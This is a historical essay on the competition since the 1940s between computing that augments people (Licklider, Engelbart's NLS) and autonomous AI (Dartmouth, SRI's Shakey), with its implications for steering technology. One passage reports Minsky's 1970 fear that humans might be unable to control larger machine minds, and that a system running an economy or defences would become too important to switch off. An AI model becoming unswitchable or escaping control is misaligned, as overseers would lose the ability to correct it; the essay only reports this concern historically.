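# Augmenting people or building autonomous machines: the rivalry in computing since the 1960s and its lessons for steering technology

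## Two aims for the computer, to 1962

Computing research has long had two aims that compete for the same money, machines and people. One is augmentation, which means building systems, such as spreadsheets, that help a person do more or better intellectual work while still directing it. The other is autonomous AI, which means building systems, such as programs that prove theorems unaided, that carry out intellectual tasks with little or no human involvement. Many systems fall between the two. Both aims had their founding texts by 1962, when each had produced few working machines.

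Since then a number of funders, laboratories and companies have taken an augmentation-first path, deliberately building aids for people before, or instead of, autonomous systems. Advocates have often believed that this path produces different results. A sceptic would answer that the machinery is much the same either way, and that the choice only determines who builds it and when. The disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to steer a technology. Differential technology development is the policy of speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. It assumes that people's choices can change the order in which capabilities arrive. A capability here is something new that a computer system, or a person using one, can do.

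### Machines that think by themselves

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in 1950. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that within about fifty years a machine would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The design of the game matters more for the later rivalry than the forecast does, because the machine has to play without help from a person. The paper closes with the hope that machines will "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

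The field got its name five years later, when John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, wanted to bring together people working on thinking machines. He chose "artificial intelligence" partly to keep clear of existing schools such as cybernetics. With Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, he drafted a plan for ten men to work for two months in the summer of 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. It listed seven topics, none of which mentioned a human user: automatic computers, the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, the measurement of how long a calculation must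 be, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. McCarthy and his colleagues conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of them.

The Rockefeller Foundation funded the meeting, though its officer Robert Morison doubted that money would be available for anything so visionary. The organisers had asked for about $14,000, and the foundation gave roughly half, according to Judith Hertog in Dartmouth's alumni magazine. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts the grant at $7,500, most of it for the academics' summer salaries and expenses. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* draws on participants' notes to describe a meeting that lasted about eight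 weeks, with three people who stayed throughout and between three and eight in the room on a typical day. McCarthy had hoped the group would produce a joint result, but it did not.

### A desk, and an amplifier

The other aim was set out earlier, in "As We May Think", published in July 1945 by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research during the Second World War. Scientists were producing more papers than anyone could read, and Bush proposed the memex, an imaginary desk that would hold a person's books, papers and letters on microfilm. Hidden Heroes' *A Machine for Thinking* quotes Bush's description of it as a "mechanized file or library". Its novelty lay in "trails", chains of association that a reader could make between documents and follow again later. The memex stored these trails but did no reasoning.

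Nobody built a memex, but people read about it. One was Douglas Engelbart, then a young US Navy radar technician in the Philippines, who came across the article in a copy of *Life* magazine in a Red Cross library.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, supplied a phrase that both camps could use. In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), he reasoned that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a large number of possible ones, and that engineers, who had long amplified physical power, could amplify the power of selection too. A person would state what counts as a solution, and a machine would run through far more possibilities than the person could and stop at one that met the test. The essay appeared in a volume that Shannon and McCarthy edited, and Ashby came to Dartmouth that summer. According to the notes that Solomonoff reproduces, on 23 July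 he described the homeostat, his electromechanical device that rewired itself whenever it became unstable and kept searching until it settled. The notes record two defects: the device kept no memory of earlier solutions, and the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of its units.

The amplifier leans towards autonomous AI, because the person sets only the criterion and the machine does everything else. Engelbart nevertheless adopted the phrase in 1962 for a programme of aids to human thought. Ideas were already passing between the two aims in 1956, and many of them concerned search.

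### Licklider's interim

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist at the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, near Boston, put the two aims in chronological order. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) took its central term from biology, where symbiosis means two unlike organisms living in close dependence. The paper first distinguished it from two familiar arrangements. An ordinary tool merely lengthens the arm or sharpens the eye. In the big automated systems of the 1950s, engineers had tried to replace people and fallen short, so the remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever had proved impractical to automate.

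Licklider could find no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, so for evidence he tried, in the spring and summer of 1957, to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours putting the figures into comparable form before he could read off the answer in a few seconds. He also found that he had chosen which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

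As data this is thin. It is one man observing himself, and Licklider joked that the main thing he did all summer was keep records. He admitted that the sample was inadequate. But the figure has an implication that he did not draw out. If a machine took over the whole 85 per cent and did it instantly, the same thinking would take 15 per cent of the time, a gain of a little under sevenfold. Any saving of time beyond that has to come from the machine entering the thinking itself. (The 85 per cent says nothing about the problems he never attempted, where the gain might be larger.)

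Licklider then compared the abilities of people and computers. He saw people as slow and imprecise, but able to handle many things at once and change their plans as new information arrived. Computers were fast and exact, but did only what they had been programmed to do. He divided the work accordingly. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, choose the criteria, judge the results and deal with the rare situations that no program covered. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, draw graphs and retrieve information. It could also offer simple evaluations of proposed actions and attempt some diagnosis and pattern-matching, though here it would "accept a clearly secondary status".

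All this had to happen at the speed of conversation. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with the computing service of 1960. The commander would formulate the problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week the computer would take five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, then print a sheet of paper twenty feet long, but the battle would already be over. Fast responses mattered in peaceful work too, because many problems are hard to state in advance, and a person who can try something, look at the result and try again may find the right question.

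Licklider meant the division of labour to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of the things people then considered their own. He pointed to a program by Herbert Gelernter at IBM that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, and made similar mistakes. He counted himself among the enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, writing that it seemed best to avoid argument with "(other) enthusiasts" by granting that thinking would belong to machines alone in the distant future.

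Licklider expected an interim before that future, in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left twenty years, which Licklider divided into five to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that "The 15 may be 10 or 500". That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but he did commit himself to a sequence, with aids to thought first and autonomous machines afterwards. He argued for investing in the first stage because those years would be exceptionally creative. On this account, an augmentation-first path does nothing to prevent autonomous AI, and it brings little benefit unless the interim is long.

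Licklider ended by listing the obstacles. A large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone, so many users would have to share it, which was called time-sharing. Memory had to become bigger and cheaper, and users had to be able to retrieve its contents by pattern as well as by name. Programming languages and input and output equipment also needed work. In ten or fifteen years, he expected "thinking centers" that combined a library with a shared computer and were connected by fast communication lines. Little on this list is specific to augmentation. Larger memories, retrieval by pattern and better programming languages would help a program that reasons alone at least as much as they help a person at a screen. Spillovers, meaning unintended help from one line of work to another, were therefore likely from the start.

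### Engelbart's trained person

In 1951 Engelbart decided to spend his career using computers and display screens to help people cope with the world's problems. He took a doctorate at Berkeley, joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California in 1957, and by 1959 had enough standing there to pursue the idea. The Air Force's research office paid for the resulting report, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), in which he defined his subject as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to find solutions. Engelbart started with a person who already has a great deal of help, whereas Licklider had compared a person with a machine.

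Engelbart argued that people never think with the brain alone. A person writing a memorandum relies on artifacts (pen, paper, typewriter), on language (including the concept of a memorandum), on methodology (plan, draft, revise) and on training in all three. He called this combination an H-LAM/T system, meaning a human using language, artifacts and methodology, in which he is trained. The system's abilities form a hierarchy. Pencil strokes make letters, letters make sentences, and drafting serves larger tasks such as organising a committee. A change at a low level can therefore spread upwards. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copied any printed line the writer passed it over. Redrafting would take little effort, so the writer could draft freely in any order, keep more complicated working notes, and eventually organise the whole job differently. The new higher-level abilities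 would in turn make use of lower-level possibilities that had gone unused. So a designer who improves the machine but not the methods and training will miss most of the gain.

Engelbart based this on a conjecture that a culture's means of handling symbols outside the head shape both its language and its capacity for effective thought. People had first learned to handle concepts in the mind, then to represent them with symbols, then to write the symbols down. In a fourth stage, a computer would move and rearrange symbols on a screen at a person's direction. The conjecture was difficult to test directly, so he tested the effect of worse means instead, making writing harder by tying a pencil to a brick.

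The test sentence, "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization", took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 in ordinary handwriting and 65 with the brick. Writing larger cut the time with the brick to 42 seconds but used more paper. Engelbart argued that if every pencil in history had been as unwieldy, record-keeping, commerce and government would have developed differently, and fewer people would have bothered to write down long arguments. In a later talk, quoted in Roach's *Writing Bricks* (2024), he called it "only a matter of happenstance" that our bodies and tools let us write as fast as we do.

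The demonstration is memorable but weak as an experiment. The timings show that a bad tool slows writing, which nobody doubted. The rest is conjecture, and Engelbart claimed only some "intuitive substantiation" for it. Adding a better tool also may not help as much as taking one away hurts, since writing may already have delivered most of the possible gain.

Engelbart proposed to start building useful systems with the machines of 1962 rather than wait for artificial intelligence, though he was not hostile to it. He at first rejected "intelligence amplifier" as a description of his goal, then accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person and tools. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first reasoning programs, had devised a way of storing symbols as linked lists, and Engelbart noticed that the links worked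 just like the trails in Bush's memex. He meant to borrow the technique and expected it to be of considerable value for augmentation.

His report is the founding text of augmentation, but in one scene the computer directs the work for a minute or so. An earlier example is plainly augmentation, with an architect at a three-foot screen having a computer "clerk" work out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. In the later scene, a fictional guide demonstrates a process in which the computer asks the questions and the person answers, and remarks that the computer is now in the executive seat. The person still starts the process and can stop it.

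The research plan relied on an unusual method that Engelbart came to call bootstrapping, in which a laboratory uses its own tools to build better ones. He recommended computer programmers as the first people to augment. Their work is hard, it is already in a form that a computer can process, and it is easy to test because a program either runs or does not. The most important reason was that the researchers were programmers themselves. He proposed that four to six of them develop aids for the kind of programming their own research required, adopt whatever helped, and use it to build the next aid. Engelbart wanted no elaborate measurement at first, and planned to use more scientific methods only if the gains were not obvious after a year or so. Electronic Design (1969), reporting on the laboratory that grew out of the plan, described the method as "a form of intellectual bootstrapping".

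McCarthy and colleagues had also listed self-improvement, as something a truly intelligent machine would do to itself. Both plans rely on the same loop, in which better tools make better toolmakers. They differ in whether the loop needs a person, which depends on what the person contributes at each turn. Bootstrapping also has a weakness as evidence, because a team that judges tools by its own convenience may end up with tools that suit nobody else.

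### How to tell whether a choice mattered

Engelbart thought equipment for rearranging text on a screen would reach the market even without his programme, but slowly, because people would change their habits a little at a time and only gradually create demand for anything more radical. Directed research could "greatly accelerate this evolutionary process" and also influence design, by guiding products towards steps that made sense in the long run. Christina Engelbart's *A Lifetime Pursuit*, a biography by his daughter and business partner, attributes to him the stronger view that digital technology would change faster than human habits and institutions, and would push society towards automating people's work instead of augmenting it, unless somebody deliberately developed those habits and institutions too. The biography was written long after the events, so it is better evidence of what Engelbart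 came to believe than of what he foresaw.

Judging such claims requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if the programme had not been funded or the choice had gone the other way. An augmentation-first path may have had one of four effects on a given capability.

| Effect of the path | What the historical record should contain |
|---|---|
| It changed nothing | Others reach the same capability at about the same date, without the programme's people, money or ideas |
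| It brought the capability forward | Others get there by their own route, but years later |
| It altered the capability's form | Others reach something comparable, while lasting features of design or control trace back to the programme |
| It produced something otherwise missing | Places that chose differently never get there, although they had the means and a use for it |

Independent invention is the best evidence for the first effect, and some already existed by 1962. Engelbart's survey of related work named interactive projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), its Lincoln Laboratory, the engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge and the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. So many groups were putting people in direct contact with computers that it is hard to credit any one of them with interactive computing. A narrower capability, such as a team writing and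 linking its documents together on screen, may be easier to credit to one group, so the answer depends a good deal on how narrowly the capability is defined. Independence also needs checking, since two inventors who both read Bush in 1945 are not wholly independent.

Comparing dates can show whether a path brought a technology forward or changed nothing, but only if the comparison specifies the number of years, because almost any lead becomes negligible over a long enough period. A two-year lead calls for different policies than a thirty-year lead. If Licklider was right about the interim before machines can do the work alone, a lead is worth most when it falls well before that interim ends. First demonstrations are also poor markers, because a laboratory prototype may precede ordinary use by decades.

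Movements of people and money show whether the two aims were separate enough for a choice between them to matter. Cliff Shaw worked both on reasoning programs with Newell and Simon and on RAND's time-sharing system for people at typewriters. The effect of money is harder to judge. The $7,500 Rockefeller grant deserves some credit for the field's name and for who met whom, but very little for Newell and Simon's program for proving theorems. They were already working on it when McCarthy went to recruit them, according to Solomonoff. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, goes further and credits the grant with initiating a new area of knowledge.

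Only comparison with places that chose otherwise can establish the fourth effect, and this kind of evidence is the scarcest. Countries and firms that declined to fund augmentation usually differed in other ways too, such as wealth, defence budgets or access to computers, and any of these could explain why a capability failed to appear. The most useful comparisons are between two groups that had similar equipment and tasks but chose different roles for the person.

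## One Pentagon office funds both aims in the 1960s

By the late 1960s, two groups at the Stanford Research Institute came close to providing such a comparison. Engelbart's laboratory, the Augmentation Research Center (ARC), was building tools for people who wrote and programmed at screens. A group under Charles Rosen was building a robot that planned its own movements. The same Pentagon office funded both groups, and they used the same models of computer.

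The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) was the main American funder of both augmentation and autonomous AI through the 1960s. It was part of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US government had founded in 1958 in response to the first Soviet satellite.

### A surplus computer and a short chain of command

IPTO grew out of a project that ARPA took on in June 1961, when the Defense Department gave it responsibility for research on command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and issue orders. The assignment came with a computer and a contractor. The Air Force had bought the computer, the AN/FSQ-32, as a back-up for its air-defence network and then decided that it did not need it. The contractor, the System Development Corporation (SDC) in California, had written much of the network's software and was losing work. The first year's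 $5.8 million all went to this project.

ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, was more interested in what computers could do besides arithmetic. In October 1962 he put Licklider in charge and largely left him alone. Licklider believed that commanders would decide better if they could converse with a computer, and that nobody could build such a system without basic research. By the time he left in 1964, he had cut SDC's funding to about a third of its original level, while the office's total budget had more than doubled. Much of the new money went to universities. Licklider's successor was Ivan Sutherland, who had written a pioneering drawing program called Sketchpad at MIT. Robert Taylor, a psychologist from NASA, followed in 1966.

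The National Academies describe an office with very few layers. A programme manager with a good idea had to convince only the heads of IPTO and ARPA, with no outside peer review. Grants ran for several years and went to teams; Taylor could not remember IPTO ever paying for one individual's research. Most of the money went to a few centres, chiefly MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Each IPTO director could choose his successor. These arrangements made IPTO fast and consistent, but they also meant that one man's opinion about the right kind of computer could determine what a laboratory across the country built.

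### What survives of the accounts

The surviving budget figures for the period are uneven. The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* gives the best-known one, for Project MAC at MIT. The project began in 1963 to develop time-sharing, and it also included computer-aided design and Marvin Minsky's AI group. Its initials stood for several things, including "Man and Computer" and "Machine-Aided Cognition".

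| Recipient | Money recorded |
|---|---|
| IPTO as a whole | About $9 million in 1963, $13 million in 1964 and $14–15 million in 1965 |
| Project MAC | $2.3 million a year, about a third of it for AI; $25 million in total from 1963 to 1970 |
| Minsky's AI group at MIT | $1 million through Project MAC, period unstated |
| McCarthy's Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) | An increase in 1965, amount unstated |
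| ARC | Sponsors known, amounts missing |
| SRI's robot, Shakey | Sponsor known, amount missing |

These numbers do not form a series. Project MAC's total averages more than $3 million a year, so $2.3 million probably describes an early year. A third of that, about $770,000, was still very large by the field's standards. In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky had started MIT's AI project with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, in return for supervising some graduate students. Newell later said that support on ARPA's scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

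Nobody can calculate from these records what share of IPTO's money went to each aim. The records are least complete for ARC, the laboratory that matters most to the comparison. Even complete accounts would not separate the two aims clearly, because Licklider and his successors used "artificial intelligence" as a broad heading that covered graphics and drawing tablets as well as theorem-proving and language processing. Time-sharing, the largest item at MIT, supported work on both aims.

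### Licklider's condition

In a memoir printed with Charles Irby's *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, Engelbart recalled sending out many proposals without success. One agency found his aims interesting but turned him down because it thought Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computing for him to find good programmers. When Licklider arrived at IPTO, Engelbart was, as he put it, "figuratively standing at the door" with his 1962 report. Licklider had publicly committed himself to partnership between people and computers, so he could hardly refuse, and Engelbart had a contract by early 1963.

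Engelbart wanted a small computer of his own, driving a display beside it. Licklider funded him on the condition that he instead connect a display to the AN/FSQ-32 in Santa Monica, more than 300 miles away, and work through a time-sharing system that SDC was still developing. The AN/FSQ-32 was the same surplus machine that had led to IPTO's first project. Later that year a data link joined it to a minicomputer in Engelbart's laboratory. The minicomputer had a memory of 8,000 twelve-bit words and read its programs from paper tape. Engelbart called the first year "very unproductive". He blamed "various reasons, not uncommon in pioneering ventures", so Licklider's condition may not account for all of the delay, but it kept him from the experiments he had proposed.

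Licklider consistently favoured time-sharing, and eight of the first nine organisations that IPTO funded in 1963 had some connection with it. This was an odd priority, since the Pentagon study that led to IPTO's creation had not mentioned time-sharing and early time-sharing systems were poor at driving graphic displays. Wesley Clark, who designed the MIT computer on which Sutherland wrote Sketchpad, had opposed time-sharing at MIT in 1960 and wanted people to have a responsive machine to themselves.

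Licklider's official argument was cost, although he had written in a 1962 paper with Clark that cost mattered less in critical military systems. The better explanation is his idea of shared "thinking centers", which he had held since 1957 and described in his 1960 paper. In April 1963 he sent his contractors a memo about linking such centres, addressed to the "Intergalactic Computer Network".

Licklider was choosing between two forms of augmentation. Shared computers gave many people access to a common store of programs and information, mostly through typewriters, while a graphical workstation gave one person a fast screen. Taylor later wrote that everyone who uses interactive computing owes Licklider a great debt, which is fair for shared computing. Licklider's record on graphical workstations is mixed, because he admired Sketchpad and chose its author to succeed him but steered Engelbart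 away from a local machine.

He then offered Engelbart more money for something closer to the original plan, but not enough to pay for both researchers and a computer. The minicomputer alone cost well over $100,000. According to Engelbart, an unexpected offer from Taylor, who was still at NASA and had read his report and proposal, saved the programme "from extinction". Together, the two grants paid for the equipment on which the laboratory began its main system. The Air Force's development centre at Rome, New York, joined later and came to manage the contracts. Even with a sympathetic director at the best-funded computing office in the country, the leading augmentation project needed a second patron to survive, and it found one partly by luck.

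### The oN-Line System

ARC's software was called NLS, for oN-Line System. Most interactive systems used typewriter terminals, but Engelbart started with screens despite their price. He reasoned that learning to use a fast display well would take years, and that displays would be much cheaper by then.

A person working on a screen has to show the computer which word or line to act on. Engineers disagreed over whether to use light pens, which the user held against the glass, or tracking balls. Engelbart's group tested a series of pointing devices at a workstation for writing and editing. The computer timed people as they selected targets, with a penalty for the time needed to correct mistakes. The mouse was consistently the best for fast and accurate selection. It was a small wooden block on wheels, based on an idea in Engelbart's old notes, and pushing it across the table turned the wheels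 and moved a marker on the screen. The group left the other devices connected for some months, until everyone had stopped using them. They also tried a knee lever and a control worked by nodding the head, but both gave people cramp.

The mouse is weak evidence that augmentation needed Engelbart, because the German firm Telefunken introduced a similar device with a rolling ball in 1968, apparently independently. The way NLS organised text was more distinctive. An NLS file was a hierarchy of short statements, like an outline, rather than one long string of characters, and every statement had an address. A user could display only the top level, open one branch, or move a branch and everything beneath it with a single command. A writer could also insert a link to a particular statement in another file, which a reader could follow by pointing at it. These links were a working version of Bush's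 trails. The same files held diagrams, program code and the laboratory's own plans.

Engelbart expected users to train. With the left hand, they could press combinations of keys on a five-key "keyset" to send letters to the computer while the right hand stayed on the mouse. Five keys give 31 combinations, enough for the alphabet. His young children learned the code in under a week. Colleagues tried to use it in an experiment on computer-aided training, but they could not tell the groups apart because everyone learned so fast. Engelbart compared easy-to-learn systems to tricycles and thought that learning to ride a bicycle was worth a few hours.

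By 1968 ARC had a time-shared SDS 940 computer serving a few workstations. The computer drew images on five-inch tubes in the machine room, a television camera watched each tube, and cables carried the picture to a monitor on the user's desk. Keeping the display equipment running took the work of one and a half people. But because the monitors showed television pictures, the laboratory could mix the computer's images with live images of faces and hands.

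Few outsiders took an interest in Engelbart's work, so he applied for a special session at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco in December 1968. He sat at a console on stage while a projector displayed his screen twenty feet high. Two leased microwave links carried pictures from the laboratory about thirty miles away. Over 90 minutes he made a shopping list and sorted it into categories, showed how the mouse worked and moved through the structure of his agenda. Jeff Rulifson, at the laboratory, explained the software by moving through the documents in which the team wrote it. Near the end, Bill Paxton's face appeared in a corner of the screen, and he and Engelbart took turns controlling the display. About 17 people took part. Research funds paid for the demonstration, and Engelbart remembered that his sponsors preferred not to know about it.

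Afterwards Irby, then an engineer elsewhere, asked the technical chief, Bill English, for a job. When the personnel department told him there were no openings, he waited until English came to get him. Wider interest came more slowly. Engelbart had expected the world to start talking about augmentation, but "it didn't happen".

The 1968 demonstration showed that linked text, a pointing device, shared screens and live video could work together, at least for practised users. It did not measure whether anyone thought better with them. The closest evidence comes from the laboratory's own work. Around 1970 ARC moved NLS to a larger computer, the PDP-10, by writing the new code on its old machine and sending it over the ARPANET, the network that IPTO was then building, to the University of Utah for testing. Engelbart thought the job went remarkably fast and gave NLS part of the credit, but no other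 team did the same job without NLS for comparison.

### Shakey

SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center opened in 1966 with a very different purpose. Rosen's group wanted machines that could collect and transmit information in a hostile environment with nobody there to direct them. They built Shakey, a wheeled box carrying a television camera, an optical range finder and feelers that sensed collisions. A person typed an instruction, and the system was supposed to work out how to carry it out.

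*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article for *Life* magazine, describes a visit during which a scientist typed an order for the robot to push a block off a platform. The robot went down a corridor, looking into each room until it found the platform, which was too high for its wheels. It then found a ramp on the far side of the room, pushed it against the platform, straightened it, drove up and pushed the block off. Darrach was a careless witness who misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and gave the robot's speed as about four miles an hour. But the task is a good example of what the software was for.

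Shakey first had to perceive its surroundings. Its program turned the camera image into a grid of light and dark points, treated sharp boundaries between them as edges, and used a few edges to pick the most likely match from a small set of known objects. The researchers made this easier by putting the robot in plain rooms with large blocks. Baseboards along the walls helped it keep track of its position.

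The robot also had to find routes. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of SRI published a method for this in 1968, known as A* (pronounced "A star"). The program keeps a list of places it could explore next and gives each one a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to place n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The program always explores the place with the lowest total of the two. Suppose one doorway is 4 metres from the robot and 7 metres in a straight line from the goal, while another is 6 metres from the robot and 3 from the goal. The totals are 11 and 9, so the program tries the second doorway first even though it is farther from the robot.

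If h never overestimates the remaining distance, A* always finds a shortest route. Straight-line distance meets this condition because no real path can be shorter. Suppose the program were about to accept a route of length 12 when one of length 10 existed. Some place on the shorter route would still be on the list, reached by the best possible path. Its score could not exceed 10, because h never overestimates, so the program would have chosen that place before accepting the route of length 12. A good estimate therefore saves a great deal of searching while still guaranteeing a shortest route.

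Moving the ramp required a plan that combined different kinds of action. Richard Fikes and Nilsson wrote a program to make such plans called STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which they published in 1971. It described the world as a list of statements, such as "the ramp is in room 4". It described each action with three sets of statements: those that had to be true before the robot could perform it, those it made false and those it made true. STRIPS compared the goal with the current list, picked an action that would make a missing statement true, and then treated that action's own requirements as new goals.

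In these terms, the block task can be solved by working backwards from the goal. To get the block onto the floor, the robot must push it, so the robot must be on the platform. Getting there requires a ramp against the platform's edge, and moving the ramp requires the robot to be beside it. Reversing these steps gives the plan. STRIPS also assumed that an action changes only what its description mentions, so pushing a ramp, for example, does not change the color of the walls. The program therefore did not have to prove after each step that the rest of the world had stayed the same.

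The scheme could combine actions in sequences that nobody had written down, but it could not create new actions or take account of relevant facts that its programmers had left out of the description. According to Darrach, the robot understood about 100 words of written English. In the National Academies' judgement, SRI's work on planning and machine vision has lasted, although ARPA's changing expectations exposed the programme to heavy criticism.

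An NLS user chose each step and the computer carried it out at once, whereas Shakey's operator set a goal and then watched. Yet part of Shakey, the most autonomous machine of its day, ended up in tools that people direct. Its A* search algorithm now helps drivers choose a road and characters in computer games walk round a wall.

### Two laboratories on either side of Stanford

The journalist John Markoff made the rivalry famous in *What the Dormouse Said* (2005), which contrasts two laboratories on opposite sides of the Stanford campus. Engelbart was trying to extend human abilities at his laboratory in Menlo Park, while McCarthy, who had moved from MIT and founded SAIL in the early 1960s, was trying to reproduce them in a machine at his laboratory in the hills. Many later accounts of computing have borrowed this contrast, which is convenient and partly true.

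Shakey, the most conspicuous attempt at an autonomous machine in the area, was at SRI, as was Engelbart's group, ARC. The robot group and ARC both used the SDS 940 and later the PDP-10. IPTO funded both projects, as well as SAIL.

McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, was also one of the main advocates of time-sharing, which makes him hard to cast as an opponent of augmentation. He wrote an influential memo on time-sharing at MIT in 1959 and worked with Licklider on an early version at Bolt Beranek and Newman. The kind of system that Licklider urged Engelbart to use in 1963, as a way to help people think, owed a good deal to McCarthy. AI researchers wanted time-sharing for their own work, because a person developing a complicated program needs to try it, watch it fail and change it. Minsky later recalled that his group at MIT had persuaded the Digital Equipment Corporation to offer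 time-sharing on its computers.

Licklider himself also had ties to both sides. Minsky had attended his seminar at Harvard in the 1940s and built electronic devices with him. In 1961, when the Air Force was weighing AI against man–computer symbiosis as research directions, Licklider recommended funding both. Four of the nine organisations in IPTO's first round received money for AI. The National Academies say he justified this by calling AI a key to advanced command-and-control systems. In 1964 he was more cautious, saying that AI researchers were working on problems that happened to be basic to command and control and were developing tools that promised to be useful there, but he avoided promising an automated command post.

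Markoff's account is stronger on what the researchers believed. Engelbart had looked for allies in AI around 1960, but people translated his proposals into the terms of their own field, where they seemed dull. He had the same trouble with specialists in information retrieval, one of whom became angry. Inside IPTO, Sutherland doubted that partnership between people and computers would last long. He asked what use a laboratory where mathematicians proved theorems with a computer's help would be once a computer could prove new theorems alone. In the distant future, he predicted, computers would sense the world and act on it directly. Licklider had conceded nearly as much in 1960, but he built a programme around the period of partnership, while Sutherland was more interested in what would follow. Even so, Sutherland continued to fund ARC and made graphics a priority.

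The two laboratories also shared a setting that had little to do with either aim. The Computer History Museum describes ARC as an uneasy mix of military research and the counterculture, with close ties to people such as Stewart Brand, editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, who helped with the 1968 demonstration. MIT Technology Review, discussing Markoff's book, treats the early days of both ARC and SAIL as part of the history that led to the personal computer. By that account, SAIL contributed to augmentation, whatever McCarthy's ultimate purpose was.

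The two groups wrote different kinds of programs. One designed commands for a trained person to use, and the other wrote planners that ran without one. But they largely shared computers, operating systems, programming languages and graduate students. The National Academies cite LISP, which McCarthy developed for programs that reason and which later became the scripting language of AutoCAD, a design tool for engineers and architects. If IPTO had refused to fund AI, it would have saved perhaps a third of Project MAC's budget and lost some of the people who most wanted interactive computing. AI researchers also relied on IPTO's funding for interactive computing, without which they would have gone back to handing in their programs and waiting for the results.

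### Forecasts and a famous retort

People often sum up the quarrel with a story about Engelbart and Minsky. Minsky says researchers are going to make machines intelligent, even conscious, and Engelbart asks what they are going to do for the people. Kevin Kelly printed a version in *Out of Control* (1994), but as something the two men were reputed to have said. Engelbart's memoir discusses his early dealings with AI researchers and does not include the exchange. Engelbart may well have held the view attributed to him, but without a witness, a date or a first-hand account, the conversation should be treated as unsourced and not cited as an event.

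The forecasts in *Life* are better documented, though disputed. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting, in "three to eight years", a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level within months. Minsky later maintained that he had been misquoted. Many of the other AI researchers Darrach asked thought the timetable too hopeful, and a common answer was "Give us 15 years". No such machine had appeared by 1978, the end of the first forecast, or by 1985, the end of the second.

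In less often quoted passages of the same article, Minsky feared that humans might be unable to control minds so much larger than their own, and that a system running a country's economy or defences would be too important to switch off. Much like the augmentation camp, he hoped machines would take over routine work and low-grade thinking, leaving people free to do as they liked. He differed from Engelbart over who would do the demanding work afterwards. Engelbart envisioned people doing more of this work and doing it better.

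Engelbart also made large promises, but he seldom attached dates to them, which makes them hard to check. He compared the augmented organisation to a snail that had evolved into a cat, with new senses and new speed. When he did imply a timescale, he was also too early. In 1968 he and his colleagues "firmly imagined" that future conferences would run like their demonstration, with speakers and screens joined from a distance, but that took about half a century to become routine. Minsky's reported forecast was about when a machine would exist, whereas Engelbart misjudged how soon other people would want to use a machine that already existed.

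## Engelbart's laboratory closes and the personal computer appears in the 1970s

Engelbart's laboratory had more than 40 people in 1972. By the end of 1976 it was down to about 15 professionals, according to SRI's *A heritage of innovation Innovations in Computing* (2022), and SRI's managers had asked Engelbart to step down. They sold the laboratory soon afterwards. Its decline coincided with a squeeze on military research money that also affected AI. Several of its best engineers had meanwhile moved a few miles to the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which the copier company Xerox opened in 1970. There they helped to develop the Alto, whose screen and mouse became the model for the Macintosh. Research on augmentation therefore lost its best-known laboratory just as some of its ideas began to spread.

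### Congress and the Pentagon ask for results

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed an amendment proposed by Senator Mike Mansfield that allowed the Defense Department to fund basic research only if it had "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress later softened the rule and then repealed it, but according to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, the pressure for applications remained.

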